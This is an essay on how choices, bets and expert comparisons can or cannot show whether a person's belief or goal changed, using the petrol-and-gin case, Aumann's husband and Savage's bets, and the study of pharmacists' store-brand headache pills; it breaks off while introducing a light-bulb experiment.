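# Motivational reform and true preferences: telling a corrected belief from a changed goal

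## Correcting a belief and changing a goal

People often act against what they say they value. A worker says in a survey that she saves too little for retirement, then leaves her contribution unchanged. New facts or a good argument can change what such a person does, either by correcting a false belief about how to get what she wants or by changing what she wants. The difference matters because most people see little wrong in correcting a mistake but are warier of changing someone's goals. Judging a disputed case requires an account of the person's true preferences, meaning the ranking of options that ought to count as what she really wants. Philosophers and economists disagree on how to define that ranking.

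In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who wants a gin and tonic. The man mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin and is about to mix it with tonic and drink it.

Some invented numbers make the structure visible. Suppose a glass of gin is worth 10 to him, a glass of petrol −50, and drinking nothing 0. He is 95% confident that the bottle holds gin. Decision theorists compare options by their expected utility: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by how likely the person thinks it is, and add up the results. For drinking, that gives

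0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 9.5 − 2.5 = 7.

Seven is more than zero, so he drinks. Now let him smell the glass first, so that his confidence in gin drops to 1%:

0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (−50) = 0.1 − 49.5 = −49.4.

He puts the glass down. His choice has reversed, but the values 10, −50 and 0 have not changed. The switch comes at a confidence of five in six, about 83%. This is belief correction, because more accurate beliefs explain the new choice and what he wants for its own sake stays the same.

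The man might also put the glass down because his goal has changed. Suppose he smells nothing and remains 95% sure the glass contains gin, but he no longer likes gin, so a glass of it is now worth −1 to him. The expected value of drinking is −0.95 − 2.5 = −3.45, so he again abstains. An onlooker who saw only that he put the glass down could not tell whether his belief or his goal had changed. Offering him a sealed bottle of real gin would help, since he would take it if he had smelled petrol but not if he had stopped liking gin. However, there is a proof that even a full record of someone's choices may not be enough to separate their beliefs from their values.

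Williams pointed out that the man has two desires, one to drink gin and one to drink what is in this bottle. He has the second only because he wants gin and believes the bottle holds it. Hubin, in *Irrational Desires*, defines a basic desire as one that is not motivated by another desire together with beliefs. Wanting a drink of water is normally basic, and wanting to turn on the tap is derived. Preferences can likewise be basic, when a person prefers something for its own sake, or derived, when they prefer an option because of what they believe it will bring. Many preferences are both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. If he learned that he would sleep soundly regardless, he would lose the second reason but still want his child to do well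 for the child's sake.

Derived preferences are easier to criticise than others. On Williams's account, a desire that depends on a false belief gives a person no reason to act, although the man with the petrol acts rationally relative to what he believes. Followers of David Hume go further and hold that, inconsistency aside, only derived preferences are open to rational criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that such criticism then seems to be of the false belief and hardly of the preference.

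### What choices reveal

Economists have long hoped to work from behaviour alone. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. He proposed to define preference by choice and drop mental states from the theory, but most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the sense still used, a revealed preference is the ranking of options that would explain a person's choices.

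The petrol example shows why beliefs have to be brought back in. If an observer describes the man's choice only by what the bottle contained, he prefers petrol and tonic to nothing. Once the observer adds his belief that the bottle held gin, the same choice reveals a liking for gin. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) builds a method on this, which is to identify the mistake and then use it to infer the goal from the behaviour. "Preferences are revealed in behavior," they write, "even if they are not implemented by behavior." The method needs assumptions that no choice can confirm, but they reply that ordinary economics needs them too. If a woman picks cake over a painful death every time she has the choice, her behaviour doesn't strictly rule out that she would be happiest with a painful death imposed on her and no choice given, though everyone sensibly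 assumes otherwise.

A person's stated values, meaning what she says matters to her or what she says she would want to choose, are a separate source of evidence. The man with the bottle says he wants gin, and once his error is known, nothing he does conflicts with that. Savers' actions match their stated values less well. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, report that two-thirds of survey respondents at one company thought they were saving too little. A third of them planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

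Advisers, employers, relatives and the savers themselves may all try to do something about such a gap. Motivational reform is a deliberate attempt, made by the person or by someone else, to change what moves that person to act. The term is descriptive, so shouting "that's petrol" and running an advertising campaign for gin both count, whether or not they improve anything.

### A factual question and an evaluative one

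Arguments about motivational reform often treat two questions as one. The first is the factual question of whether a belief or a basic preference changed, and the second is the evaluative question of which of the conflicting preferences should count as the person's own.

Knowing whether a belief or a goal has changed does not settle which preference is the person's true one. Suppose a man who is trying to stay sober believes that the bottle on the table holds water. Someone tells him, truthfully, that it is gin, and he drinks it. As in the petrol case, only his belief has changed, since his craving and his wish to stay sober are the same as before. Yet he may well say that he stands by the choice he made in ignorance. Conversely, many people whose goals change because they come to love music or a child would not call their older preference the true one.

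Information can change a preference without correcting a belief. A man who hears that his brother has drunk himself to death may lose his taste for gin, though he has learned nothing new about gin or what it would do to him. The news caused the change without showing that his old preference rested on an error.

Some economists would say that people's goals never change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing, with only prices, incomes and information changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that appetites change with hormones, blood sugar and age, and that self-restraint is hard to make sense of if nobody's motives ever change. The objection seems a good one. A model with fixed tastes can fit almost any behaviour if the modeller can choose what the underlying taste is for, and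 fitting the behaviour does not show that the person's mind works that way.

Expected utility theory does not help answer the evaluative question. It defines what makes a set of preferences consistent, and many different sets meet that definition. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, concludes that the theory has no concept of a true preference. His example is a prize-winner who can choose between €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. If she thinks of both prizes as gains, the gamble looks attractive. If she thinks of the €100 as already hers, the gamble means risking it, and she may keep the money. She has every relevant fact in both cases. Sugden holds that it would be a mistake to ask which choice shows her true preference and which is biased. Economists who believe that people have a consistent underlying ranking would disagree, but they need to explain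 how to find it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden similarly argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that when irrelevant features of the setting sway people's choices, it is far from obvious which of those choices, if any, should count.

### Why the petrol is an easy case

The man is mistaken about one plain fact, and the evidence for it is overwhelming. To take him from 95% confidence in gin down to 1%, the smell has to be about 1,900 times as likely if the liquid is petrol as if it is gin, and the smell of petrol easily meets that threshold. His aim is also settled. No part of him wants petrol, so nobody has to weigh one of his desires against another. He also agrees with the correction at once. He will thank whoever stopped him, and he is right to by the standards he already held.

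A person's agreement afterwards would be poor evidence by itself that a belief had been corrected. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family press him to become a soldier because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams imagines the family's rhetoric moving Owen so strongly that he comes to want to join the army and to believe that family honour is a reason to. He would then agree with his relatives as warmly as the other man agrees about the petrol. But his relatives would not have corrected any factual mistake, and nothing Owen wanted beforehand would have led him to join.

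Much ordinary persuasion falls between the petrol and Wingrave cases. Williams observes that a person may want some development because he has never properly imagined it, and may lose the desire when he does, alone or with someone else's encouragement. One could call that a corrected belief about what the thing would be like, or a change of taste caused by vivid description. Williams doubts that there is a sharp line between the two, and sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He considers this vagueness a merit in a theory of practical reasoning, but it makes it harder to decide whether a particular act of persuasion was a correction.

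People may also be tempted to make hard cases easy by assuming what a person's settled aim is. Williams notes that when someone who needs medicine denies any interest in his health, others may still say he has a reason to take it, because they think that at some level he must want to be well. Often he does, but anyone who wants to pass off their own goal as his can make the same assumption.

### When choices and interests come apart

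Beshears and colleagues use "normative preferences" to mean the preferences that represent a person's actual interests. They list five conditions under which people's choices are likely to differ from these preferences. Their evidence comes mostly from saving and investment.

In passive choice, people keep whatever default somebody else has set. At four companies, 25% to 43% of employees had joined the savings plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up. When the companies enrolled everyone who did not opt out, 86% to 96% were in the plan. If we treated these choices as revealed preferences, we would have to conclude that most employees opposed the plan under the first rule and favoured it under the second.

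Complexity has a similar effect, since people put off hard decisions and misjudge options they do not understand. Participation is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds on a plan's menu. When two firms offered employees a single preset contribution rate and investment mix, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points.

Inexperience is a problem because people learn from feedback. New credit-card holders pay five times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each fee paid cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. People can't learn about retirement through this kind of repeated feedback before they retire.

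Companies can use marketing to sell the same thing at very different prices. Fees for funds that track the same index of 500 American shares differ by a factor of ten, and differences in service do not explain the gap.

A person's choices over time can conflict even when she has made no factual error. Beshears and colleagues consider an investment that costs 4 and returns 6 one period later, and a person who gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. Well in advance, she halves both amounts, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 to her. On the day, she halves only the return, so it is worth −4 + 3 = −1. She will therefore sign a binding commitment beforehand, but without one she will back out every time.

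These conditions are warning signs, and only some of them point to a false belief like that of Williams's man about the petrol. Workers who put their savings into their own employer's shares do resemble him, since surveys find that they wrongly think those shares less risky than a diversified fund. Marketing may mislead a buyer about a fund or simply make her fond of the brand. A default may make workers believe that someone has recommended it, or it may just let them procrastinate. The woman with the investment knows that it costs 4 and returns 6, so she has no false belief to correct. Calling her advance plan the true preference and her last-minute refusal the lapse assumes an answer to the evaluative question, and Beshears and colleagues accept that such cases call for normative assumptions that her choices don't supply. They would also give some weight to people's own reports, on the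 sensible ground that it would be strange to infer someone's real interests without considering her view of them.

### Criteria for a true preference

Several criteria have been proposed for identifying a person's true preference. All of them imply that the man should put down the petrol, but they can lead to different conclusions when the fact is less plain or the aim less settled. The criterion of informed choice defines a person's true preference as the one she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. Fit with stated values favours the option that best serves what she says matters to her. Consistency with accepted principles favours choices that follow the general rules of decision she accepts, and requires revising any choice that breaks them. Endorsement counts only the preferences she approves of on reflection, which excludes a smoker's craving if he wishes he didn't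 have it. The last criterion concerns how a preference was formed, and discounts one that came from manipulation or from getting used to having few options, however content the person now is with it.

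## What bets cannot show: a husband and his wife's operation

To apply the criterion of informed choice, an observer has to correct a person's false beliefs without changing his goals, so the observer must first tell the two apart. Decision theorists have long hoped to make this distinction by studying people's bets. Someone who would rather win ten dollars if it rains than if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage made this idea rigorous. He listed consistency conditions for choices among bets and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. Economists came to treat those probabilities as the person's beliefs.

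The game theorist Robert Aumann sent Savage a counterexample, later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). A man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Someone tries to learn how likely he thinks she is to survive by offering him bets on the result. But money will be worth less to him if she dies, so he may choose a bet that pays if she lives even though he expects her to die.

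Economists call this state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money varies with health. The assumption causes them little trouble until they try to infer a person's beliefs from his choices.

Savage conceded that the problem was serious. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, quotes him as "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Savage also proposed to describe the prizes more fully, so that the man wins "$50 and my wife has lived" or "$50 and my wife has died". A prize's worth then cannot vary with the state, because the state is part of the prize. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory requires the man to rank every way of attaching prizes to states, which now includes a bet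 that gives him $50 and a living wife if she dies. Baccelli also objects that the new description excludes state-dependent utility by definition, even where economists have good reason to study it.

The man's bets would reveal his beliefs if ten extra dollars would improve his life by the same amount whether his wife lived or died. This could be true even if he loves her and her death would make him wretched. The difficulty arises only when an extra dollar is worth more to him in one outcome than in the other.

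### Swapping one belief for another

Suppose that a bet pays *a* dollars if she lives and *b* dollars if she dies. Let *p* be the probability he gives to her living, and let each dollar be worth *u* to him if she lives and *v* if she dies. The expected utility of the bet is

*p* × *u* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *v* × *b*.

His belief *p* appears only as a multiplier of *u*, and 1 − *p* only as a multiplier of *v*. Now take any other probability *q* between 0 and 1, and rescale the worth of a dollar to match. Replace *u* with *u* × *p*/*q*, and replace *v* with *v* × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The expected utility becomes

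*q* × (*u* × *p*/*q*) × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (*v* × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) × *b*.

Both *q* and 1 − *q* cancel, which leaves the original formula. Every bet has the value it had before, so a man with the second belief and the second set of values would make the same choices as a man with the first belief and the first set of values. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the same argument for any finite number of states. A parallel theorem covers people who may also be irrational.

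Savage proved that the probabilities are unique, but only among descriptions in which a prize is worth the same in every state. Even when someone meets all of Savage's conditions, many other descriptions, each with its own probabilities, fit his choices as well as the one Savage picked.

The same problem arises when the man changes his mind. Ticket A pays $10 if his wife lives, and ticket B pays $25 if she dies. At first he gives her a 50% chance of living, and a dollar is worth 1 to him whether she lives or dies. Ticket A is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and ticket B is worth 0.5 × 25 = 12.5, so he takes B, but the next day he takes A.

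Perhaps the surgeon has given him good news, and he now puts her chance of surviving at 80%. Ticket A is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and ticket B 0.2 × 25 = 5. Or perhaps he has learned nothing and still puts her chance at 50%, but after a night at her bedside he cares much less about money he would have to spend without her. With a dollar now worth 1.6 to him if she lives and 0.4 if she dies, ticket A is worth 0.5 × 1.6 × 10 = 8 and ticket B 0.5 × 0.4 × 25 = 5.

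One observer thinks the husband corrected a belief, and another thinks his goal changed. Offering him more bets on the operation won't settle their disagreement, because on both accounts a bet that pays *a* dollars if his wife lives and *b* dollars if she dies is worth 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* to him. A third observer could say that his confidence that she would live rose to 60%, while a dollar came to be worth 4/3 to him if she lives and 1/2 if she dies. That account gives every bet the same value as the other two do, but it implies that he partly learned something and partly changed his goal.

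His bets do show that a dollar paid if she survives now counts four times as much, relative to a dollar paid if she dies, as it did the day before. An observer with independent grounds for thinking that his values stayed the same can conclude that the odds he gives her have risen fourfold, whatever they were before. A talk with the surgeon just before the switch would be some evidence of that, but not conclusive, because the same talk might have made him feel for the first time what losing her would mean.

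### Four husbands

Some kinds of state-dependent utility do show up in a person's choices. Baccelli imagines four ways the husband might react to his wife's death, and only two of them would show an observer that his utility is state-dependent.

The first husband would become cautious if his wife died. A sum of *x* dollars is worth *x* to him if she lives but only the square root of *x* if she dies. He puts her chances of survival at 50%. Suppose he also thinks there is a 10% chance that she lives and comes home within a week. With $100 at stake, a bet on the early return is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him and a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he bets on the early return. With $9 at stake, the bets are worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so he bets on her death. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would have to conclude that he thinks the early return both more and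 less likely than her death. The reversal breaks one of Savage's conditions, so the observer would know that something was wrong.

If his wife died, the second husband would turn ascetic and regard money as a burden. He would therefore rather hold a ticket that can never pay than one that pays if she dies. If this preference reflected only his beliefs, he would have to think her death less likely than an impossible event, so this is again a clear sign that his bets don't show his beliefs alone.

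The third husband would be so devastated by his wife's death that no sum of money could matter to him. He thinks she has an even chance of living, but because he is indifferent to anything he might win if she dies, he bets exactly like a man who is certain that she will live. The fourth would be downhearted if she died and would enjoy each dollar half as much. He also thinks she has an even chance, but when he bets, he gives a dollar a weight of 0.5 if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. An observer using Savage's method would infer that he believes her chance of living is two in three. Both of these husbands meet all of Savage's conditions, so the observer would see no sign of the error.

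Such an error could do harm. Baccelli suggests that the husband might be a surgeon whose wife wants his expert opinion before she agrees to the operation. If she relied on a decision theorist who inferred that opinion from his bets, she could consent to an operation that he privately thinks is as likely to kill her as to cure her.

### Why a coin is easier

Bets can expose a false belief when the person has no stake in the outcome beyond the bet. In an example from Köszegi and Rabin, a woman has just watched a fair coin land heads six times. She can bet on heads or tails for the next flip. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she wins $1 with probability 0.55. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she wins $1 with probability 0.45. If she thought the two sides equally likely, she would bet on heads, for a 27.5% chance of winning rather than 22.5%. If she bets on tails anyway, she must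 think tails has at least a 55% chance, which is false because the coin is fair. Köszegi and Rabin attribute her mistake to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

Once they know her error, they can use it to infer her tastes. Suppose that after six heads she chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and that after six tails she chooses the reverse. Each time she ties the blueberries to the result she wrongly expects, so they can conclude that she likes blueberries more.

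The rescaling argument applies to her as well. If she gives tails a 60% chance and values a dollar at 1 whichever way the coin lands, she will bet like a woman who gives tails a 50% chance and values a dollar at 1.2 on tails and 0.8 on heads. Köszegi and Rabin say that someone who explained her bets by a taste for betting money on changes could infer nothing from her choice of berries. They are right if the taste is confined to money, but if everything she might win, including berries, were worth more to her on tails in the same proportion, she would also choose berries as if she gave tails a 60% chance.

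We can reject this second description because it is absurd. People do not care how a coin lands, and it would be very strange if prizes became more valuable on tails after six heads and more valuable on heads after six tails. Köszegi and Rabin call their assumption "painfully reasonable" and accept that it cannot be checked against choices. They base it on general knowledge of people, including that gamblers will say tails is due. Nobody has comparable grounds for assuming that a husband does not care whether his wife lives.

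They acknowledge this limitation. An investor in the stock market will be poorer if the market falls, and will presumably need money more, so her bets on the market reflect her needs as well as her forecast. Even so, the likely direction of the bias can be informative. If she bets that her shares will rise, even though she would then need the winnings less, she is probably more optimistic than the bet alone suggests. Similarly, if we know only that money would be worth less to the husband if his wife died, we can treat the belief inferred from his bets as an upper limit on how likely he thinks she is to live.

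The coin also has known odds, so Köszegi and Rabin can call the woman's belief false. A single operation has no agreed odds. Even if an observer could prove that the husband's confidence had risen from 50% to 80%, that would show only that his belief had changed, and the observer would need medical evidence to show that the change was a correction.

### Betting on something else

Tsakas still uses bets but changes what they are about. In his example, a man is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, and may recover within the year. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she ends up $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If a dollar were worth the same to her in both cases, her indifference would mean she gives him a 90% chance of recovery, since 0.9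 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000. But she would value money more if her husband were healthy and could share it.

Now suppose that the husband is in a trial of a promising drug, with an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife knows these odds but not which he got. He does not know that he is in a trial, so expecting a benefit cannot help him. An experimenter asks her two questions. If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug? If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he had the drug? The experimenter pays her for accuracy on whichever question applies. She can collect winnings on the first question only if he recovers, so a dollar is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo, and the state-dependence does not affect how she bets. The same holds for the second question.

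Say she answers 80% and 40%. Let *r* be the chance she gives to his recovery while she does not know which treatment he got. Her answers have to average out to the 50% chance of the drug that she was told about:

0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5, so *r* = 0.25.

The probability she gives to each combination follows.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| He had the drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
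| He had the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The placebo does nothing, so her belief about his recovery given the placebo is the belief she would have had without any trial. That is 0.05 out of 0.50, or 10%, whereas the standard reading of her insurance decision put it at 90%. Knowing her belief, we can also infer her values from her indifference about the policy. At a 10% chance of recovery, she would be indifferent only if a dollar were worth 81 times as much to her when he is well as when he is not. These numbers are extreme, but they show that the standard method could mistake a strong pessimist for a strong optimist.

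The method works only if four conditions hold. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care which treatment he had. She must believe that the placebo does not change his chances. She must accept the announced odds of 50%. And she must think that the drug makes some difference, because otherwise her two answers would be equal and the equation would have no unique solution. If the first condition holds, bets can test the fourth, but Tsakas acknowledges that they cannot test the other three. The first is open to doubt here, since a woman whose husband stayed paralysed might feel cheated to learn that he had received the placebo.

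Tsakas replies that an investigator can choose another question if one proves unsuitable. The investigator might tell the wife that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. She would then be asked how likely it is that the doctor was genuine, first supposing that her husband recovers and then supposing that he doesn't. A version of this would suit the husband in Aumann's letter, who would be questioned before and after he switches tickets. The first observer was right if the husband's belief that his wife would survive rose from 50% to 80%, and the second was right if it stayed at 50%.

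### Watching many choices

Another approach is to vary what people know and see how their choices change. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proved that an analyst can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two levels of information, if one level is strictly more informative than the other. One level is enough if the analyst already knows how reliable the information is.

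Frequencies can help, as a simplified loan example shows. Suppose a credit check comes back clean for 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default. A loan officer approves exactly those with a clean check, who make up 55% of all applicants. If *r* is the share who would repay, then 0.9*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 0.55, so *r* = 0.5. If the officer's expectations match the facts, he also gives each applicant a 50% chance of repaying before he sees the check. The analyst can then work out what the officer believes after each result, and learn from his approvals how he weighs a good loan against a bad one.

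UCLA Economics' *Identifying Beliefs from Choice Data* applies the idea to a manager who hires few people from a minority group. He may think they are less qualified, or he may not want to work with them. If his firm introduces job tests, they should affect his hiring differently in the two cases, because better information changes beliefs but not tastes. Better diagnostic equipment could likewise help show whether a doctor prescribes a drug because she thinks it works or because its manufacturer pays her.

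The premise that information never changes tastes is the weak point for anyone studying motivational reform. It implies that any change following new facts must be a change of belief, so anyone who accepts it has already decided whether a belief or a goal changed. The premise seems reasonable when the information is a credit score, but less so when a husband is listening to a surgeon describe his wife's condition.

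The assumption of accurate expectations matters too. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2020), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, showed in theory and by experiment that analysts who overlook that beliefs about a group may be false will misclassify the resulting discrimination as a matter of taste. They would then treat an error as a goal, when better information might correct it. Lu's method also needs many similar choices, as Tsakas notes, and the wife has only one operation.

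### Asking about imaginary cases

The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking people about situations they are not in. Baccelli explains the method using the same husband. Besides offering him real bets, the investigator asks him to rank imaginary lotteries over combined outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Each lottery has its own stated chance that his wife survives, which he is to take as given. His own opinion of her chances therefore doesn't affect his answers, which reveal only how much he values money if she survives and if she dies.

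The investigator might ask the man with the two tickets to suppose that his wife has an even chance of survival, and then ask how large a prize if she dies would be as good as $10 if she lives. If he says $10, a dollar is worth the same to him either way. His real bets imply weights of 0.8 for her survival and 0.2 for her death, so he must believe that she has an 80% chance of surviving. If he says $40, a dollar is worth four times as much to him if she lives, and the same bets imply that he believes her chance is 50%.

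The method also requires that the husband's imaginary and real preferences agree within each state. According to Baccelli, comparisons that hold the chance of survival fixed are not enough to determine his beliefs, so the full theorem also requires him to imagine and rank lotteries with different chances of survival. He might have to say, for instance, that he prefers "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed". Nobody could offer him that choice, since it would mean choosing whether his wife lives. The investigator therefore has to trust his report of what he would prefer, much as one trusts any statement of a person's values.

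Baccelli concluded from this that identifying beliefs in such cases requires evidence about preferences beyond choices. In the 2019 paper he qualified this claim for some people who do not maximise expected utility. A very cautious person, for example, might consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the least favourable one, so different bets can be judged by different probabilities. In some such cases, no single rescaling of the value of money can reproduce all the person's choices, so the choices do identify the beliefs. Even this result assumes that the worth of a prize does not depend on which bet the person took, and choices cannot confirm that assumption. Baccelli still holds that choices alone do not identify the beliefs of people who maximise expected utility.

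Tsakas's method uses only bets, but it too relies on knowledge that doesn't come from the wife's choices. Its first three conditions rest on common sense about what she cares about and believes. The assumption that she doesn't mind which treatment her husband had is much easier to accept than the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers.

### Whether the real belief matters

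*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) reports that some theorists have denied that this is a problem. For them, treating a dollar as worth the same in every state is just a convenient way to split choices into probabilities and values. The resulting probabilities may differ from what the person actually thinks, but they predict the person's bets equally well, so these theorists see no need to know the real beliefs.

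They are right about the bets. An insurer who wants to know whether the paralysed man's wife will buy a policy can safely use the 90% figure. Tsakas answers that people often want to know someone's beliefs for other reasons. Someone deciding whether to buy a house may ask a property expert where prices are heading, and does not care what the expert would bet. Researchers who suspect that partisans fool themselves about their candidate's chances need to know what the partisans really expect. The insurer's figure could also mislead someone trying to predict whether the wife will book a holiday for the two of them next summer.

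Telling a corrected belief from a changed goal is another such purpose. The two accounts of the man with the tickets predict the same bets, so a theorist who only wants to predict his bets has no reason to prefer one account. The surgeon who spoke to him that morning does, because if he switched because he now thinks his wife has an 80% chance, and the surgeon knows the real figure is much lower, she ought to speak to him again.

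## What informed buyers choose: headache pills

When an investigator cannot tell from a person's choices what she believes, he can compare them with the choices of people who know more. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets online for $6.29 and 100 of its own-label tablets, with the same active ingredient, dose and directions, for $1.99. A shopper who pays the extra $4.30 may wrongly believe that Bayer relieves headaches better, or she may want something that only Bayer gives her, such as the comfort of a familiar name. Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015), in *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, tried to separate these explanations by finding out what pharmacists buy for themselves.

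Across all headache remedies, pharmacists chose a national brand such as Bayer or Tylenol 9% of the time, compared with 26% for the average consumer. The gap suggests that many buyers of national brands are making a mistake, if informed choice is the criterion.

### Shopping baskets and a quiz

The market-research company Nielsen gives households scanners and asks them to scan every packaged product they buy. Bronnenberg and colleagues used its records of 125,114 American households from 2004 to 2011. They also surveyed the panel about occupations in 2008 and 2011, and about headache pills in 2011. Respondents had to pick the active ingredients of Advil, Aleve, Bayer, Excedrin and Tylenol from a list of six, or say they did not know.

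The average respondent answered 59% of the quiz questions correctly, compared with 85% for registered nurses, 89% for pharmacists and 90% for doctors. Nurses did far better than lawyers, who have more schooling and earn more, so the quiz measured something more specific than general education.

Shoppers who could name none of the ingredients bought store brands just over 60% of the time, and those who could name all five did so nearly 85% of the time. This comparison may overstate the effect of knowledge, since someone determined to save money might both read labels and buy cheap pills. Comparing shoppers by occupation is more reliable, because a wish to save money on headache pills is very unlikely to be why someone became a pharmacist.

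Pharmacists might still differ from other people in what they earn or where they shop, so Bronnenberg and colleagues adjusted for income, age, family make-up and other household characteristics, and compared purchases from the same retail chain, local market and quarter. They matched pills on active ingredient, form and strength, and included only purchases from chains where the panel had bought both the national and the store version that quarter. After these adjustments, pharmacists and doctors were 15 percentage points more likely than people outside health care to buy the store brand. The gap was about the same among shoppers with no current job, who are unlikely to get free samples or staff discounts.

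Knowledge seems to account for most of this gap. Among shoppers who named every ingredient and fully agreed that store brands are "just as safe", being a pharmacist or doctor added only 3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But Bronnenberg and colleagues concede that the safety question has no clear right answer. In 2006, for example, store-brand acetaminophen was recalled because some pills could contain metal fragments.

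Chefs favor store brands when they buy plain ingredients, as pharmacists do when they buy headache pills. They chose store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average consumer, and the gap was still 12 points after the adjustments. Pharmacists and doctors were no more likely than the average consumer to choose store brands of these staples, so their expertise in medicine did not carry over.

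The results were much weaker for most other food and drink. Across 241 categories, chefs leaned towards the store brand in 148 and the national brand in 93. On average, being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only 2%, whereas being a pharmacist or doctor lowered it by about a quarter across 50 health categories. Chefs know food well and still often pay extra for national brands, so most shoppers who do the same are probably not mistaken about quality. Even in health care, some professionals recommend national brands of contact lens solution because they doubt the quality of store brands.

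### What the word "mistake" depends on

In Bronnenberg and colleagues' model, a shopper buys the national brand if she thinks its advantages are worth at least the extra price, but their true worth to her may be higher or lower than she thinks. Suppose she thinks Bayer is worth $5 more to her than store-brand aspirin. Since it costs only $4.30 more, she buys it. If Bayer is truly worth only $1 more to her, she would gain $4.30 − $1 = $3.30 by switching to the store brand, but if it is truly worth $5 more, she would lose 70 cents.

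She buys Bayer in both cases, so we can't tell the true figure from her purchase. To estimate it, Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that informed shoppers judge the brand's worth correctly, and that its true worth is the same for informed and uninformed shoppers who are otherwise alike. They allow that the brand may be worth something for its comfort, familiarity and reliability. But if a pharmacist won't pay $4.30 for these things, they infer that the other shopper would also be better off keeping her money. Without the assumption of equal worth, the pharmacist's choice shows only what Bayer is worth to pharmacists, and doesn't support calling the other shopper's purchase a mistake.

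A placebo effect would break the assumption. Suppose a shopper's faith in Bayer gives her extra relief worth $5, while a pharmacist without that faith gets none. Both are then buying the right pill. If someone convinced the shopper that the two pills were equivalent, she would switch and lose relief worth $5 to save $4.30. Bronnenberg and colleagues would count this as a gain of $4.30, when it is a loss of 70 cents. They acknowledge the problem and note that it is especially serious for drugs, because earlier studies have found placebo effects from brand names. The change would still be a belief correction, since she wants headache relief both before and after, but it would leave her with less of what she wants.

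The model also allows for shoppers who give weight to packaging when "the correct weight is 0". But no fact about aspirin shows that a shopper should not care about the box. If she likes the Bayer box for its own sake, her preference is basic, and anyone who calls it an error is judging her goals.

Bronnenberg and colleagues offer some evidence that experts and other shoppers want the same things. The two groups make similar choices on features such as tablets versus gelcaps. Doctors presumably care at least as much as anyone about the quality of medicine, so they ought to lean towards national brands if those are better. These are good reasons to doubt that experts care less about quality, but they don't rule out a difference in how much the two groups value familiarity. Years of handling drugs under their chemical names could weaken a pharmacist's fondness for Bayer without correcting any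 belief about it.

Besides knowing more facts, pharmacists know which facts matter and how to reach a sensible decision about medicine. Bronnenberg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their analysis which of these differences matters most. Part of the gap may therefore come from errors of reasoning, which a list of ingredients would not correct. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Cox, Coney and Ruppe in which telling consumers that the active ingredients were similar had no discernible effect on their choices.

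Under all the study's assumptions, spending would fall by an estimated 13.5% if everyone chose headache remedies the way pharmacists and doctors do and prices stayed the same. The benefit to consumers would be worth only about 4% of current spending. It is smaller than the saving because national brands are estimated to have some real value even for the people who would switch.

### Giving people the facts

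Another way to study informed choice is to give people information and watch the same people choose again. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with 1,533 Americans, who had $10 to spend on one compact fluorescent light bulb or a pack of four traditional incandescent bulbs. Most of them chose at 15 pairs of prices, read two screens of information, and then chose at the same prices again. The researchers picked one choice at random and carried it out with real money and bulbs, which gave people a reason to choose honestly.

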